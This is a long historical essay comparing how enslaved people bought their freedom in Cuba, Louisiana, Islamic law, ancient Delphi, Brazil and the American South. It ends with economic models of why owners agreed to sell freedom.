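In early Havana, slaves paid far more for their freedom than buyers paid for slaves. De la Fuente Garcia studied 82 grants of freedom from 1601 to 1610, all from the books of one notary, because those of the city's other two are lost. He puts the price of freedom 65 percent above the market price in his summary and about 63 percent above it in the body of the article. He concludes that manumission in Havana was mainly a business in which owners recovered what they had spent and made a good profit, even though the deeds might cite the love of God.

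Part of that difference probably reflects which slaves bought their freedom. Some had skills that helped them save but also raised their price, and the comparison cannot adjust for this because the deeds seldom mention a slave's occupation. These slaves may also have been healthier than those sold on the market. None of the 82 grants mentions an illness or physical defect, whereas the sale records do so fairly often, and sick slaves would have lowered the average market price. The true premium is therefore uncertain, though these differences are unlikely to explain all of it. Research on Seville found a similar premium, but a study of Buenos Aires between 1776 and 1810 found none.

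The slaves themselves paid in just over half of the outright purchases. Relatives paid in about a fifth, and white people with no stated family tie paid in nearly a quarter. About 15 percent of those who paid handed over another slave they owned, as some Roman slaves had done with a *vicarius*.

Coartación accounted for nine of the 82 cases and usually cost less than an outright purchase. But a fixed price protected a slave only while her market value was rising. After a certain age that value fell every year, so a slave who paid slowly could end up paying more than any buyer would have offered for her.

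The 1842 rules on appraisal should have removed any premium, and some evidence suggests that Cuban appraisers could get prices right. In *The Level and Structure of Slave Prices on Cuban Plantations*, Moreno Fraginals, Klein and Engerman (1983) used valuations of more than 4,200 plantation slaves from between 1856 and 1863, mostly from inheritance disputes, debt cases and insurance policies. They trust these figures because people on both sides of each valuation stood to lose if it was wrong, and they found that the prices matched those in other sources. Valentina's first valuation, in which nobody was on her side, was 58 percent above what Vieta had paid for her. The second, made after the bribery had come to light, was only 8 percent above what he had paid.

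### How purchases failed

Before the regulations, owners and slaves usually made their agreements orally, and afterwards many owners still avoided registering them. Veeser (2025), in a review of Varella and Manuel Barcia's *Wage-Earning Slaves*, points out that the new rules brought taxes as well as duties, so an owner saved money by leaving an agreement unregistered. When an owner later denied the agreement, the slave had little evidence to show a judge. Owners also tended to leave the coartación out of the deed when they sold a slave. Even when a document existed, there was usually someone willing to question it.

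Francisca Sierra had only a promise of freedom, which her owners had made in gratitude after she brought up two children for them. The owners died in debt, and she went to a creditor, a free black man named Lorenzo Manzano, until her wages had paid him off. Her late mistress's brother then claimed her for another debt, which he said was for the funeral. In 1855 she took her case to two authorities, bypassing the síndico.

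Síndicos' offices took slaves' savings and gave them informal receipts, but staff sometimes kept the money, and the receipts later proved almost useless as evidence. The rules of 1865 required the offices to send the savings to the municipal treasury.

An owner who could not stop an enslaved person from buying their freedom could try to set the price too high for them to pay. In 1874 a cook and laundress named Juana Criolla protested against her valuation. Her owner said she was 30, an age at which she would fetch a good price, but she said she was over 50. She called the price "an impossibility", set so that she could never be free.

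A slave who went to court could lose the wages she was saving. While a case was pending, the authorities often moved her from her owner's house to a *depósito*, a public shelter or holding place, which hired her out and kept what she earned. Veeser compares the practice to convict leasing in the United States. Vieta made a similar complaint from the owner's side when Valentina went to a depósito, because other people were now profiting from her work. In 1879 the síndicos of Havana asked whether slaves with claims might work on their own account and bank their wages, "instead of remaining months and even years" in the depósitos.

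An owner therefore gained from delay even if he expected to lose. A claim might pass through síndicos, notaries, scribes, bailiffs, state attorneys and mayors, any of whom could hold it up or take a bribe.

### Whether it was "false manumission"

Varella and Barcia conclude that coartación became "almost without exception, false manumission". On their account, owners built an unofficial market in coartados, who kept paying but never became free. The colonial government found coartación useful for delaying abolition. *The Promised Freedom Patronage and the Final Years of Coartacion* (Varella and Barcia, 2020) describes one scheme from that period, by Manuel Castellanos y Mojarrieta, in which municipal savings banks would have helped slaves buy themselves. Slavery lasted in Cuba until 1886.

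De la Fuente and the legal historian Ariela Gross argue in Yucatan Times' *Slaves Who Bought Their Freedom* (2020) that slaves and free people of colour in Cuba turned coartación from a customary practice into a right and eventually got it into legislation. Free relatives and neighbours supplied money and legal help, so each person who became free could help others do the same. People of colour in Virginia and Louisiana made similar efforts with much less success.

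Varella and Barcia judge coartación by what it promised, while de la Fuente and Gross compare it with what slaves could get elsewhere. Valentina's chances were poor, but they were better than those of a slave in Virginia.

But "almost without exception" is a claim about numbers, and Varella and Barcia say their sources made counting impossible. They worked largely from complaints and disputes, and a coartada whose owner took her last payment and signed the deed had no reason to complain. Deeds of freedom, on the other hand, leave out everyone who gave up. According to a review in Jotwell, Chira found that coartación accounted for 75 percent of manumissions in nineteenth-century Santiago de Cuba. We can't work out from this what share of coartados finished paying, but it does show that a good many in that city did.

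Sales records give some idea of how many slaves had started paying. Laird Bergad, Fe Iglesias García and María del Carmen Barcia found that coartados made up 13 percent of the slaves sold in Cuba between 1790 and 1880, and thought their share of the whole slave population was similar. It may have been lower, since coartados could ask for a new owner and so were probably sold more often than other slaves. According to Varella and Barcia, the colony's development board, the Junta de Fomento, complained in 1845 of "infinite" numbers of coartados.

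Time and place probably explain part of the disagreement. Santiago was in the east, which had few large sugar plantations. Amores Carredano studied Havana court files from 1800 to 1820 and found that some judges and lawyers grew more sympathetic to slaves, even as plantations spread. He thinks the authorities were partly trying to avoid unrest. The bleakest evidence comes mostly from Havana after 1842, when the law stated the right most clearly and owners had the most reason to evade it.

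Using the courts was hard even in the cases that Amores Carredano reads optimistically. Atanasio de Lima, a slave in Havana, sued for a share of his dead father's property, which he called "the price of his freedom". His owner supported him, presumably because the owner hoped to be paid out of the inheritance. Atanasio's able lawyer told the court that everyone had seen slaves buy themselves once they had saved enough, and that owners respected slaves' property. The case ran for three years, and the file breaks off without a clear result. The lawyer charged nearly 500 reales, or about 62 pesos, which was more than the first payment that would later buy the status of coartado.

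### Louisiana before and after 1803

Louisiana also had coartación under Spanish rule, but later lost it. French law had made manumission difficult there, and planters expected that to continue when Spain took over in the 1760s. According to 64 Parishes, they could not keep coartación out, and slaves such as Felipe, who petitioned for his freedom in 1793, took their claims to Spanish judges. Free people made up about 3.5 percent of the colony's black population at the start of Spanish rule and 12 percent four decades later. Historians attribute much of that increase to coartación, though some owners were also freeing their own children.

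After the United States bought Louisiana in 1803, the planters could make their own laws. Within a few years they had removed or sharply cut back slaves' rights to own property, to seek protection from a cruel owner and to buy themselves. Under an act of 1807, nobody could be forced to free a slave. This ended coartación as a right, because a slave who had the full price could no longer ask a judge to make her owner accept it.

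De la Fuente and Gross attribute the difference from Cuba to what freedom implied in each place. Cuban society had many ranks, and a freed slave entered one of the lower ones, so freedom raised no question of equality. In the southern United States, politicians were building a democracy in which all white men were equal citizens, and a growing free black population did not fit into it. Slaves in Louisiana could still buy their freedom after 1807, but only if their owner agreed.

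## Contracts, trustees and broken promises in other slave societies

In most slave societies a slave could not make a binding contract, so she could not sue if her owner agreed a price for her freedom and then went back on it. Cuba dealt with this by having síndicos bring claims for slaves. Islamic jurists let a slave make a contract with her owner, but only to buy her freedom. At Delphi in Greece, owners sold slaves to a god on condition that the slaves would be free. Brazil left the matter to custom until 1871, when parliament gave slaves a right to buy their freedom. In the southern United States a slave could usually rely only on the owner's word.

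### Mukataba

In Islamic law, *mukataba* is a contract by which a slave buys her freedom, usually in instalments. Jurists based it on verse 24:33 of the Qur'an, which tells owners to write a document for slaves who ask for one, "if you know any good in them", and to give them some of God's wealth. The verse does not set out the terms, presumably because its first hearers knew them. Jurists worked out the details from about the 720s, and their version may have differed from the older practice. They generally took the verse as advice rather than a command, so an owner could refuse.

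*İslâm-Osmanlı hukukunda kitâbet (mükâtebe) akdi*, a study of the kitâbet contract in Islamic and Ottoman law, explains that a slave who agreed to the contract immediately gained the legal capacity to do business and owned what they earned. They were still a slave, but the law treated them in some respects as a free person. The price of freedom could be property or a service.

A Roman owner could take back a slave's peculium, but an owner who signed a mukataba gave up his claim to everything the slave earned in return for a claim to one fixed sum. In the same contract, he promised to free the slave once that sum was paid.

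If she could not pay, she lost all three and became an ordinary slave again. According to a saying of Muhammad in *The Mukatab*, a chapter of the ninth-century collection Sunan Ibn Majah, a slave who has contracted for a hundred uqiyya and paid all but ten is still a slave. An uqiyya was 40 dirhams, so this slave has paid 3,600 dirhams and could still be denied freedom over the last 400. Shia jurists also recognised a second form of the contract, in which each payment freed a matching share of the slave.

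Jurists disagreed about who could help a slave with her payments. Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, would not let an owner take a guarantee from a third party. According to Muslimmuna's *The Mukatab*, he reasoned that a guarantor who paid would get nothing for his money, because the payment would neither buy him the slave nor free her. The rule protected guarantors, but it also kept a slave from using a richer friend's credit to win over a doubtful owner.

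A Shia tradition in Thaqalayn's *Chapter on the Contract of Manumission (mukataba)* offers the slave more help. An imam rules that charity funds should pay what she still owes, citing verse 9:60 of the Qur'an, which lists freeing slaves among the uses of charity. In another tradition on the same page, a slave offers to pay early if the owner will take less. The imam Musa ibn Ja'far allows the reduction if the owner makes it as a gift, but not if the two bargain over it, presumably because he thought a discount for early payment was too close to interest.

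Some jurists also relaxed other rules in favour of freedom. Islamic Law Blog's *The Emancipatory Ethic?* (2026) describes how Ibn Qudama, a jurist of the Hanbali school who died in 1223, accepted irregular contracts if they ended in a slave's release. A slave who had borne her owner's child became free when he died, and Ibn Qudama held that this applied even if she had murdered him.

All these sources record what jurists thought the law should be. They do not show how often owners agreed to a contract, or what happened to a slave who accused her owner of breaking one.

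### Sales to Apollo

About a thousand inscriptions at Delphi record the release of more than 1,200 slaves between roughly 200 BC and AD 100. Owners usually freed them by selling them to Apollo, whose temple stood there. A slave who had raised the money for her freedom could not buy herself, so she entrusted the purchase to the god. The owner took the money and sold her to Apollo on terms that made her free.

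Arsinoa, a woman born into slavery in her owner's house, became free in this way for ten minas of silver, or 1,000 drachmae. In Attic Inscriptions Online's translation, *Manumission at Delphi of Arsinoa, slave of Xenon*, her owner, Xenon of Athens, acknowledges that he has the full price. Nobody may claim her as property for the rest of her life, and she may do whatever she wishes and go wherever she likes.

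The record also names a guarantor, Eudokos of Delphi, as the city's law provided. If anyone seized Arsinoa as a slave, Xenon and Eudokos had to produce the deed of sale and uphold it. They were liable if they did not, so at least two men had a personal reason to defend her.

Apollo had the same role as the friend in the Roman purchase *suis nummis*, but unlike a friend, he could not die, fall into debt or refuse to let the slave go.

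The owner's family might still contest the sale afterwards, and about two-fifths of the records include a clause giving someone's approval. In a record from 165 BC in Attalus, a collection of translated Greek texts, Euphranor of Lilaia sells a woman named Phalakra with the consent of his son and daughter, who might otherwise have claimed her as part of their inheritance.

The inscriptions gave freed slaves unusually good proof of their status. Zelnick-Abramovitz notes in *Women and Children in Delphic Paramone-Clauses* that they summarized longer documents kept in public archives or in private hands. Someone who wanted to deny Arsinoa's freedom would have had to dispute both the inscription and the original document.

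Most historians treat the sale to Apollo as a legal fiction. Others object that people at Delphi believed in the god, and that a slave sold to him may have been less free than the word "fiction" implies. Arsinoa's right to go wherever she wished suggests that the temple, at least, expected no service from her.

### Freedom with a duty to stay

Phalakra paid Euphranor four minas for her freedom but could not leave, because her sale included a *paramone* clause. These clauses obliged a freed person to stay and serve for a stated time, often until the owner's death. Phalakra had to stay until Euphranor's son married, and she could not know when that would be. About a third of the slaves freed at Delphi owed this kind of service, and a few inscriptions record a second release, from the paramone. Zelnick-Abramovitz traces the practice back to Athens in the fourth century BC.

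Phalakra's price was less than half of Arsinoa's. An owner who would keep a woman's labour for years could ask less for her freedom, but Arsinoa may also have been younger or more skilled. Skill does seem to have raised the price. In 155 or 154 BC a slave named Damon, who worked with a doctor, bought his freedom for six minas. Attalus' *Manumission of Damon by a Doctor* describes this as above average, though below the price of a female musician.

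The records start when the slave already has the money, so they do not show how she earned it, or how many owners took a slave's savings or raised the price before she could buy her freedom through Apollo.

Historians disagree about whether someone in Phalakra's position was free at once and owed service as a kind of contractual debt, or remained a slave until the boy married. The answer could decide whether a child she bore in the meantime was free, a question that Brazilian lawyers argued about two thousand years later.

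### Brazil before 1871

Slaves in the Portuguese colonies bought their freedom under customary law. Oliveira writes that self-purchase remained under the owner's authority, although slaves used savings, gifts, negotiation and lawsuits to get free. Portugal never made a rule like Spain's. From 1768, according to Silva Júnior (2020) in *No limiar da escravidão*, a Spanish decree required an owner to free any slave who offered her full value in lawfully earned money.

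A Portuguese code of 1603, which stayed in force in Brazil after independence, treated manumission as a gift that an owner could take back if the freed person proved ungrateful. In the 1820s José Bonifácio, a leader of Brazilian independence, proposed giving slaves a legal right to buy their freedom, and a draft constitution recognised contracts between owners and slaves. But the constituent assembly closed in 1823 without adopting the draft, and the constitution that Emperor Pedro I issued the next year protected private property.

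Chalhoub (2011) argues in *The Precariousness of Freedom in a Slave Society* that owners relied on this power to keep slaves under control. The Brazilian state never stopped them from freeing slaves, but they resisted every attempt to let a slave become free without the owner's consent.

Freedom did not always bring much security. In Salvador, a law of 1835 charged freed Africans 10 mil-réis a year to stay in the city and barred them from buying land or houses. From 1859, a freed African found on the streets at night without a note from a Brazilian citizen had to pay 3 mil-réis, at least three days' earnings, or spend eight days in prison.

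### The dispute over the conditionally freed

In the samples historians have studied, 30 to 40 percent of Brazilian manumissions came with a condition, such as serving until the owner died. Brazil's own laws barely covered these cases, so lawyers turned to the Roman rules on the statuliber, a slave freed conditionally by a will.

In October 1857 Caetano Soares asked the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers about a woman whose owner's will freed her but required her to serve someone else for a time. If she had a child before that time was up, was the child free? The supreme court had ruled in 1847 that a woman named Joaquina was a slave and in 1857 that a girl named Jacintha was free, though both their mothers were serving out a condition when they gave birth.

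Soares thought the child was free. In Roman law, a person with temporary use of another's property could keep its fruits, but a slave's child did not count as fruit. The child also took the mother's status, and she had already received a right to freedom. Perdigão Malheiro agreed. He thought the will freed the mother immediately and imposed a duty to serve on her alone.

Augusto Teixeira de Freitas, a celebrated jurist and the institute's president, thought they had misread the Roman rule, which decided only whether the child belonged to the owner or to the person using the mother's services. In his view, a conditional manumission was a gift that had not yet taken effect, so until the mother met the condition she was "a slave with a right to freedom", and her child was a slave too.

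Soares replied that Roman ideas on the subject no longer suited the times. A week later Freitas resigned the presidency. He wrote that if lawyers could not abolish slavery, they should grant the slave every possible favour but not call him free, because doing so would only mock him.

The majority sided with Soares in December, though Silva Júnior cautions that nobody has shown how much the institute's opinions influenced the courts. Freitas was compiling Brazil's civil laws for the government, and in the notes to the second edition, in 1865, he argued that an owner could still sell a conditionally freed person but could no longer punish her like his other slaves. In 1875 a minister ruled again that the children were free. The novelist Machado de Assis later mocked the argument in verse as a fight of "Digest against Digest".

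Lawyers in Havana had argued over a similar point in 1856. A slaveholder from Santiago complained in a newspaper that people were poaching other men's slaves by giving them the fifty pesos for a first payment, after which the slaves demanded a change of owner. José Ignacio Rodríguez defended the practice. He argued that a coartado had become part-owner of himself, and that his master could use only the share of him that was still unpaid for. Antonio Bachiller y Morales, then a síndico, answered that a man was either a slave or free.

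The older law supported Bachiller and Freitas. But in their view, a woman who had paid nine-tenths of her price, or served nine of her ten years, was still as much her owner's property as at the start.

### The Brazilian law of 1871

The Rio Branco Law, which Brazil adopted on 28 September 1871, gave slaves the right to buy themselves. It is best known for declaring the children of slave mothers free from birth, although owners could keep them at work until they were 21. The text is in The Free Womb Project's *The Rio Branco Law*.

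Article 4 allowed a slave to build up savings from gifts, legacies and inheritances and, if her owner consented, from her own work. The government had to arrange for the money to be kept safe. When she died, half of it went to her husband and half to her other heirs, so her owner could no longer treat it as his own.

A slave who could pay her value had a right to freedom, and arbitrators set the price if she and her owner could not agree. She could also raise money by promising someone else up to seven years of work, if her owner consented and a judge approved.

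The article repealed the rule that let owners take freedom back for ingratitude. It also settled part of the question that had divided the lawyers in 1857. A conditionally freed person who stopped serving kept her freedom, but the authorities could make her work the rest of her time in a public establishment or for a private employer.

Lawsuits over freedom now followed a quick procedure, with an automatic appeal whenever the slave lost. Owners had to enter every slave in a national register, and a slave whose owner neglected to do so became free one year after the register closed. In Brazil the owner now needed the document, whereas Equiano's shipmate Joseph Clipson had needed a certificate to show that he was free. Generosa, a slave who belonged to a merchant in the interior of Rio de Janeiro province, claimed freedom for herself and her two children on the basis of both her savings and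 a missing registration. Her case reached the supreme court in December 1872.

Coffee planters were furious about the law, Chalhoub writes, and it took months of turmoil to get it through parliament. The law protected money that a slave already had, but her owner could still refuse to let her earn any. People who became free under the law spent five years under government inspection and had to hire themselves out, and the state could force anyone it considered idle to work.

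### Hiring out in the American South

Slaveholders in the southern United States often hired slaves out by the year. Some let a slave find his own work, pay them a fixed sum and keep the rest of his earnings, but he had no way to enforce the terms. Moses Grandy, who ran canal boats between Norfolk, Virginia, and Elizabeth City, North Carolina, paid for his freedom three times. In 1842 he told his story to the abolitionist George Thompson, who published it to help him buy his relatives out of slavery. Documenting the American South reproduces his account.

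As a boy, Moses Grandy was hired out at auction every January for a year. One employer, Richard Furley, paid 70 to 90 dollars a year for him and gave him a pass to look for work. Moses paid Furley 20 or 30 dollars more than that and lived on the rest of his earnings. When Moses's owner, James Grandy, came of age, he took Moses back and charged him almost twice as much. Moses then took on canal boats belonging to James's brother-in-law, a Mr Grice. He gave Grice half of what he received for freight, and fed and paid the crew out of the other half.

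Grandy was soon making good money, and Grice and his wife advised him to buy his freedom. James asked for 800 dollars and said he could get 1,000 at any time. Grice reminded him that Grandy had been his childhood playmate and had earned him more than any five of his other slaves. James agreed to take 600.

Grandy paid in instalments and got a receipt for each one. When he made the last payment, James tore up the receipts and told him not to worry, promising him his free papers on the next court day. James then put him off day after day, left town until the court session was over, and sold Grandy to a man named Trewitt for another 600 dollars. Other guests at James's boarding house were so disgusted that they turned James out with his luggage.

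James's sister sued him in Moses's name and lost. By Moses's account, the court held that Moses and everything he earned belonged to James until James had given him free papers at the courthouse and Moses had lived in the North for a year and a day. The receipts probably would not have helped him, because by this reasoning the money he paid James was already James's.

Trewitt offered Grandy the same bargain, and Grandy spent two and a half years earning another 600 dollars. Trewitt went bankrupt as Grandy finished paying. On Christmas morning, Trewitt sent Grandy with a letter to a Mr Mews, who read it and told him, "Well, you belong to me." Trewitt had borrowed 600 dollars from Mews with Grandy as security, and had kept taking Grandy's payments afterwards. Even an honest owner could have ruined Grandy by running into debt, because a slave who was buying himself was still an asset that creditors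 could take.

Grandy swore he would never try again. But Enoch Sawyer, who owned Grandy's wife, wanted to buy him, and Grandy gave in because he feared being kept from seeing her. He had paid Sawyer 230 dollars towards his freedom when Sawyer, who had debts of his own, sent him to work in the cornfields. After eight months Grandy refused to go on. He got Sawyer to sign a paper agreeing to take 600 dollars, and went to find a lender.

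Captain Edward Minner, an old customer, offered to lend Grandy the money without interest. Sawyer then said he would not sell after all. Minner showed the signed paper to a group of white men, and even a canal overseer notorious for his cruelty said that Grandy should go free. Sawyer gave in and accepted 650 dollars.

Minner bought Grandy to free him, as a trusted friend might have done in Rome, but Grandy could not have gone to court if Minner had changed his mind. Grandy worried that some accident might still cost him his freedom before he had repaid the loan. When rheumatism kept him off the boats, he had himself carried into the Dismal Swamp, where he cut timber whenever he had the strength. He took three years to repay Minner and get his free papers.

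The three prices came to 1,850 dollars, apparently not counting the 230 Grandy had already given Sawyer. The story rests largely on Grandy's memory, and Thompson was collecting evidence against slavery. But Grandy was careful to credit the white people who had helped him, and their help makes the weakness of his legal position plainer, because James won in court even though his own sister, brother-in-law and fellow lodgers were against him.

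Some owners kept such bargains. Grandy's daughter Catherine, whom a slaveholder had bought in New Orleans, agreed to pay 1,200 dollars for her freedom and four dollars a week until she had it. She took in washing and then became a stewardess on a Mississippi steamboat, where she made about 60 dollars a month from wages, tips and selling fruit. After the weekly payments, and with no other expenses, she could have saved the price from her steamboat income in about 28 months. She paid in full, received her papers, and then worked with her sister Charlotte until they had saved another 1,200 dollars for Charlotte's freedom. Louisiana no longer forced owners to sell slaves their freedom, so both women depended on their owners to keep their word.

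In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs describes how her grandmother baked crackers at night, sold them, and saved 300 dollars towards buying her own children. The grandmother's mistress borrowed the money and died without repaying it. The executor, the mistress's son-in-law, said the estate was insolvent and the law did not let him pay. He kept the silver candelabra the mistress had bought with the loan.

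### Laws against freeing slaves

Southern lawmakers also restricted owners who wanted to free slaves. Manumissions rose sharply in Virginia after the American Revolution, and white citizens called for a ban on them. The legislature did not impose one, but in 1806 it required freed slaves to leave the state. De la Fuente and Gross, in Yucatan Times, call this the first step towards a society in which black people could only be slaves. A woman who bought herself in Virginia might now have to leave behind her husband, her children, and other relatives she could have helped or who could have helped her.

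Grandy came up against Virginia's restrictions when he sailed from Boston to Norfolk to buy his fifteen-year-old son. The mayor told Grandy that his landing was illegal, gave him nine days to leave, and said he would sell him "for the good of the State" if he stayed longer. The boy's owner wanted 450 dollars and refused the 300 Grandy had brought. Grandy later sent the full price from New York.

In Alabama an owner had to petition the state legislature for permission to free a slave. According to Chalhoub, the legislature approved about 200 releases between 1829 and 1839, in a state with some 120,000 slaves. In the 1850s several states banned manumission altogether, so even a slave with the money and a willing owner could not buy her freedom there.

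### The four requirements compared

The table scores each system on the four things self-purchase requires. The scores are based mainly on the rules, but in practice slaves often got less, as in Cuba.

| System | A fund the owner leaves alone | A price he cannot raise | A promise he must keep | Proof of the new status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, bargain with a living owner | Weak: custom only | None | None, unless a friend bought her in order to free her | Good if he freed her before a magistrate |
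| Rome, freedom by will on a condition | Good: if the heir blocked her payment, she was free | Good: the will fixed it | Good once the owner had died | Partial: heirs could hide the will |
| Spanish America (Cuba from 1842) | Partial: delays and dishonest officials ate into savings | Good after the first payment | Good in law, though owners often evaded it | Partial: many agreements went unregistered |
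| Mukataba | Good from the day of signing | Good: the contract fixed it | Good unless she defaulted | Partial: a written contract |
| Delphi | None before the sale | None before the sale | Good, though paramone could delay her departure | Good: an inscription and a guarantor |
| Brazil before 1871 | Weak: custom only | None | Weak: the owner could revoke freedom | Partial: freed Africans also needed a citizen to vouch for them |
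| Brazil from 1871 | Partial: savings were safe, but she needed consent to earn | Good: arbitrators could set it | Good: she could sue | Good: owners had to register their slaves |
| Southern United States | None | None | None | Weak: free papers, and in Virginia a duty to leave |

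## Why an owner would sell a slave her freedom

In most slave societies an owner could refuse to sell a slave her freedom, yet many owners sold it. Economists explain this mainly by the kind of work the slave did. An owner could use force to get cotton picked, because he could weigh the cotton every evening. He could not as easily tell whether a slave trading for him on another island had got the best price she could. If he wanted her to try, he had to offer her a reward, and freedom was the largest one he had.

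### Work that is hard to watch

Most leading historians of slavery now accept that slave labour may often have been more productive than free labour, according to *Were slaves cheap laborers?* (2021), a study of labour costs in the American South. Adam Smith had thought that slaves always produced less because they had little reason to work hard. But force could work well, and an owner who paid his slaves rewards was giving back part of what he had taken from them.

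Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* summarises an explanation that the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea offered in 1984. Some tasks need mainly physical effort and others need care. The threat of pain can make a person dig more, but it also makes her anxious, and anxious people are careless. Owners therefore did better to use rewards where carelessness was expensive.

Dari-Mattiacci, a scholar of law and economics at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the main difficulty was asymmetric information. The slave knows how hard she has worked, but the owner has to guess from signs such as her hours, the harvest or the volume of sales. When the signs are reliable, threats work well, because a slave who believes them will work hard and the owner seldom has to carry them out. When the signs are poor, he has to threaten something worse, since an idle slave may escape punishment. He will also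 often punish a slave who worked hard and was unlucky. Injuring her damages his own investment, especially if he has paid for her training, so beyond some point a reward costs him less than punishment.

Suppose that working hard causes a slave 10 units of discomfort, and that her owner sees only whether the result is good or bad. To make hard work worthwhile for her, he must set the punishment for a bad result, or the reward for a good one, to at least 10 units divided by how much her effort raises the chance of a good result.

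| | Field work | Trading abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result if she works hard | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of a good result if she idles | 5% | 40% |
| Smallest punishment or reward that makes her work | 11 | 50 |
| Average punishment for a slave who works hard | 0.6 | 20 |
| Average reward for a slave who works hard | 10.6 | 30 |

In field work, rewards are cheaper than punishment only if each unit of punishment does the owner 19 times as much damage as a unit of reward costs him. In trade, the damage only has to be more than one and a half times the cost. The necessary reward is also larger in trade, at 50 units compared with 11 in the field. Dari-Mattiacci uses this difference to explain why some Roman slaves became richer than senators.

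Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci usually make the same predictions, because work that needs care also tends to be hard to check. They disagree about jobs such as fine weaving. An owner can take his time inspecting the cloth, so Dari-Mattiacci would expect threats to work, whereas Fenoaltea would expect a frightened weaver to spoil it. Dari-Mattiacci argues that his model better explains why owners of skilled slaves often combined rewards with beatings.

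### Why the reward was freedom

An owner could reward a slave with cash, better food or a day off and still keep her as a worker. *Were slaves cheap laborers?* notes that most slaves could hope for a small wage or a token bonus at best. The need to reward slaves therefore doesn't by itself explain why some owners offered freedom.

The economist Ronald Findlay connected the two in a 1975 model. As Bodenhorn (2010) describes it in *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia*, the owner uses both coercion and payments to get effort from a slave, and the slave saves part of the payments until she can buy herself. The share of her life that she spends in slavery depends on how productive she is and how much it costs to supervise her. Bodenhorn objects that Findlay models only the owner's choices, apart from the slave's decision about what fraction of her pay to save. Real slaves also bargained,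 worked slowly and ran away.

Owners did pay slaves in some places, as Findlay assumes. The Maryland Chemical Works in Baltimore gave its slaves 50 cents a week, and 25 cents a day more for extra work at night or on Sundays. The historian T. Stephen Whitman estimated that a man could buy himself fairly quickly by saving a third of this. But even someone who earned the extra money seven days a week would have made only about 117 dollars a year. Saving a third of that, he would have needed 15 years to reach the 600 dollars that Moses Grandy's owners asked, so Whitman's estimate can only hold for people whose price was much lower.

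Dari-Mattiacci asks why an owner would sell a slave her freedom for savings he could have taken. He had reason to do so because a slave who expected to lose her savings would not have earned them. The North Carolina Supreme Court seems to have understood this in 1845, in *Waddill v. Martin*. A dead man's slaves had long kept the profits from cotton they grew on their own plots, and the court refused to let his heirs divide the money as part of his estate. Bodenhorn thinks that if slaves had learned that their savings were unsafe, promises of reward might have stopped motivating them altogether. Grandy's experience shows that a slave could not rely on judges to take the court's view.

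### What the owner stood to gain

An invented example shows where the owner's profit comes from. It ignores the chance that the slave will die, so her forced work brings her owner 50 a year for ever, after the cost of her keep. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, that income is worth 500 today, because 500 lent at that rate would also bring in 50 a year.

The owner now promises to free her in six years for a payment of 500. She works harder, and he receives 60 a year. Six yearly payments of 60 are worth about 261.3 today, and 500 in six years is worth about 282.2, so the bargain is worth about 543.5, which is about 43.5 more than he would have without it.

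If the promise brings no extra effort and she still yields 50 a year, the offer is worth exactly 500 to him. The final payment only replaces the income he gives up, so all his profit comes from the additional 10 a year. He therefore prefers a long term. Over twelve years the same extra effort would be worth about 68 to him, if freedom twelve years away still made her work harder.

She also has to raise the 500. If she saves it from her own earnings and can lend her savings at 10 percent, she must save about 65 a year on top of the 60 she gives the owner. She would then be producing about 125 a year beyond her keep, two and a half times what the owner got from her by force. A slave working in trade might manage this, but a field hand almost certainly could not and would need relatives or a lender to pay.

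The bargain is also weak because the owner can take the 500 at the end of six years and keep the slave, as James Grandy did. She would still be worth 500, so cheating her would leave him 500 better off. That gain is worth about 282 to him today, more than six times the 43.5 he would make by keeping his word. If she expects him to cheat, she will not work any harder, and he will lose even the 43.5. An owner who meant to keep his word could therefore benefit from a court that would hold him to it.

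In nineteenth-century Maryland, some dealers, whom Bodenhorn, drawing on Whitman, calls manumission brokers, made a business of such promises. A slave whose owner would not bargain could ask a broker to buy him in return for a fixed number of years' hard work. The broker filed a deed with the county court, binding himself to free the slave at the end of the term. If the slave did not work as promised, the broker could sell him. With the figures above, a broker who paid 500 for a slave and got 125 a year from his work would recover the money with interest in about five and a half years. At 60 a year, it would take nearly nineteen, so this business, too, depended on slaves producing far more for the promise of freedom than under threat of whipping.

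### Evidence from Rome, the Atlantic world and Virginia

Dari-Mattiacci's main historical case is Rome between the third century BC and the third century AD. Roman armies were then conquering places more urban and better educated than Rome, such as Syracuse, the home of Archimedes, which they took in 212 BC. Educated captives came onto the market just as Roman commerce needed agents who could act alone, and owners had to reward such people. Later conquests brought in fewer educated captives. Trade weakened from the second century AD, more of the economy went back to farming, and owners could again rely on force.

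The timing fits the theory, but much else changed over those six centuries. Conquest also supplied many new slaves, so owners could more easily replace those they freed. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, agrees that frequent manumission gave Roman slaves a reason to cooperate with their owners, and contrasts this with slavery in the Americas.

Dari-Mattiacci's later article, *Slavery and Information* (2013), extends the comparison to the Atlantic world. It finds that in both settings slaves whose work was hard to monitor had a better chance of becoming free. The theory predicts this pattern, but other explanations would also produce it. Slaves who handled money had more opportunity to save, and those who worked close to the owner had more opportunity to win his affection.

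Bodenhorn studied individual entries in the registers that Virginia's counties kept of free black residents, which listed their ages, heights and complexions. From about 15,000 entries he obtained 745 usable records of freed slaves, and estimated what fraction of a normal lifetime each had spent in slavery. Tall people got out earlier than short ones. Men got out somewhat earlier than women, and people of mixed race earlier than other black people. Bodenhorn takes height as a sign of strength and health. He concludes that more productive slaves were buying their way out sooner, with money or good work, even though they were worth more to keep, and that owners were mostly not getting rid of weak or useless slaves.

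His figures cover only people who became free, so they show who became free early but not whether a strong slave was more likely than a weak one to become free at all. The registers rarely list occupations, so he cannot test directly whether work that was hard to supervise led to freedom. Mixed-race slaves may also have become free early because their owner was their father.

### Other reasons to let a slave go

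An owner who sold a slave her freedom at the market price could use the money to buy another slave, and if she paid more, he could keep the difference. Bodenhorn cites research by the economist Shawn Cole, who found that slaves in Louisiana who bought themselves paid on average 19 percent more than the market price. For a slave worth 500, that premium is 95, about twice the gain from extra effort in the example. An owner who wanted a younger slave did especially well when an ageing one paid a price fixed in her prime.

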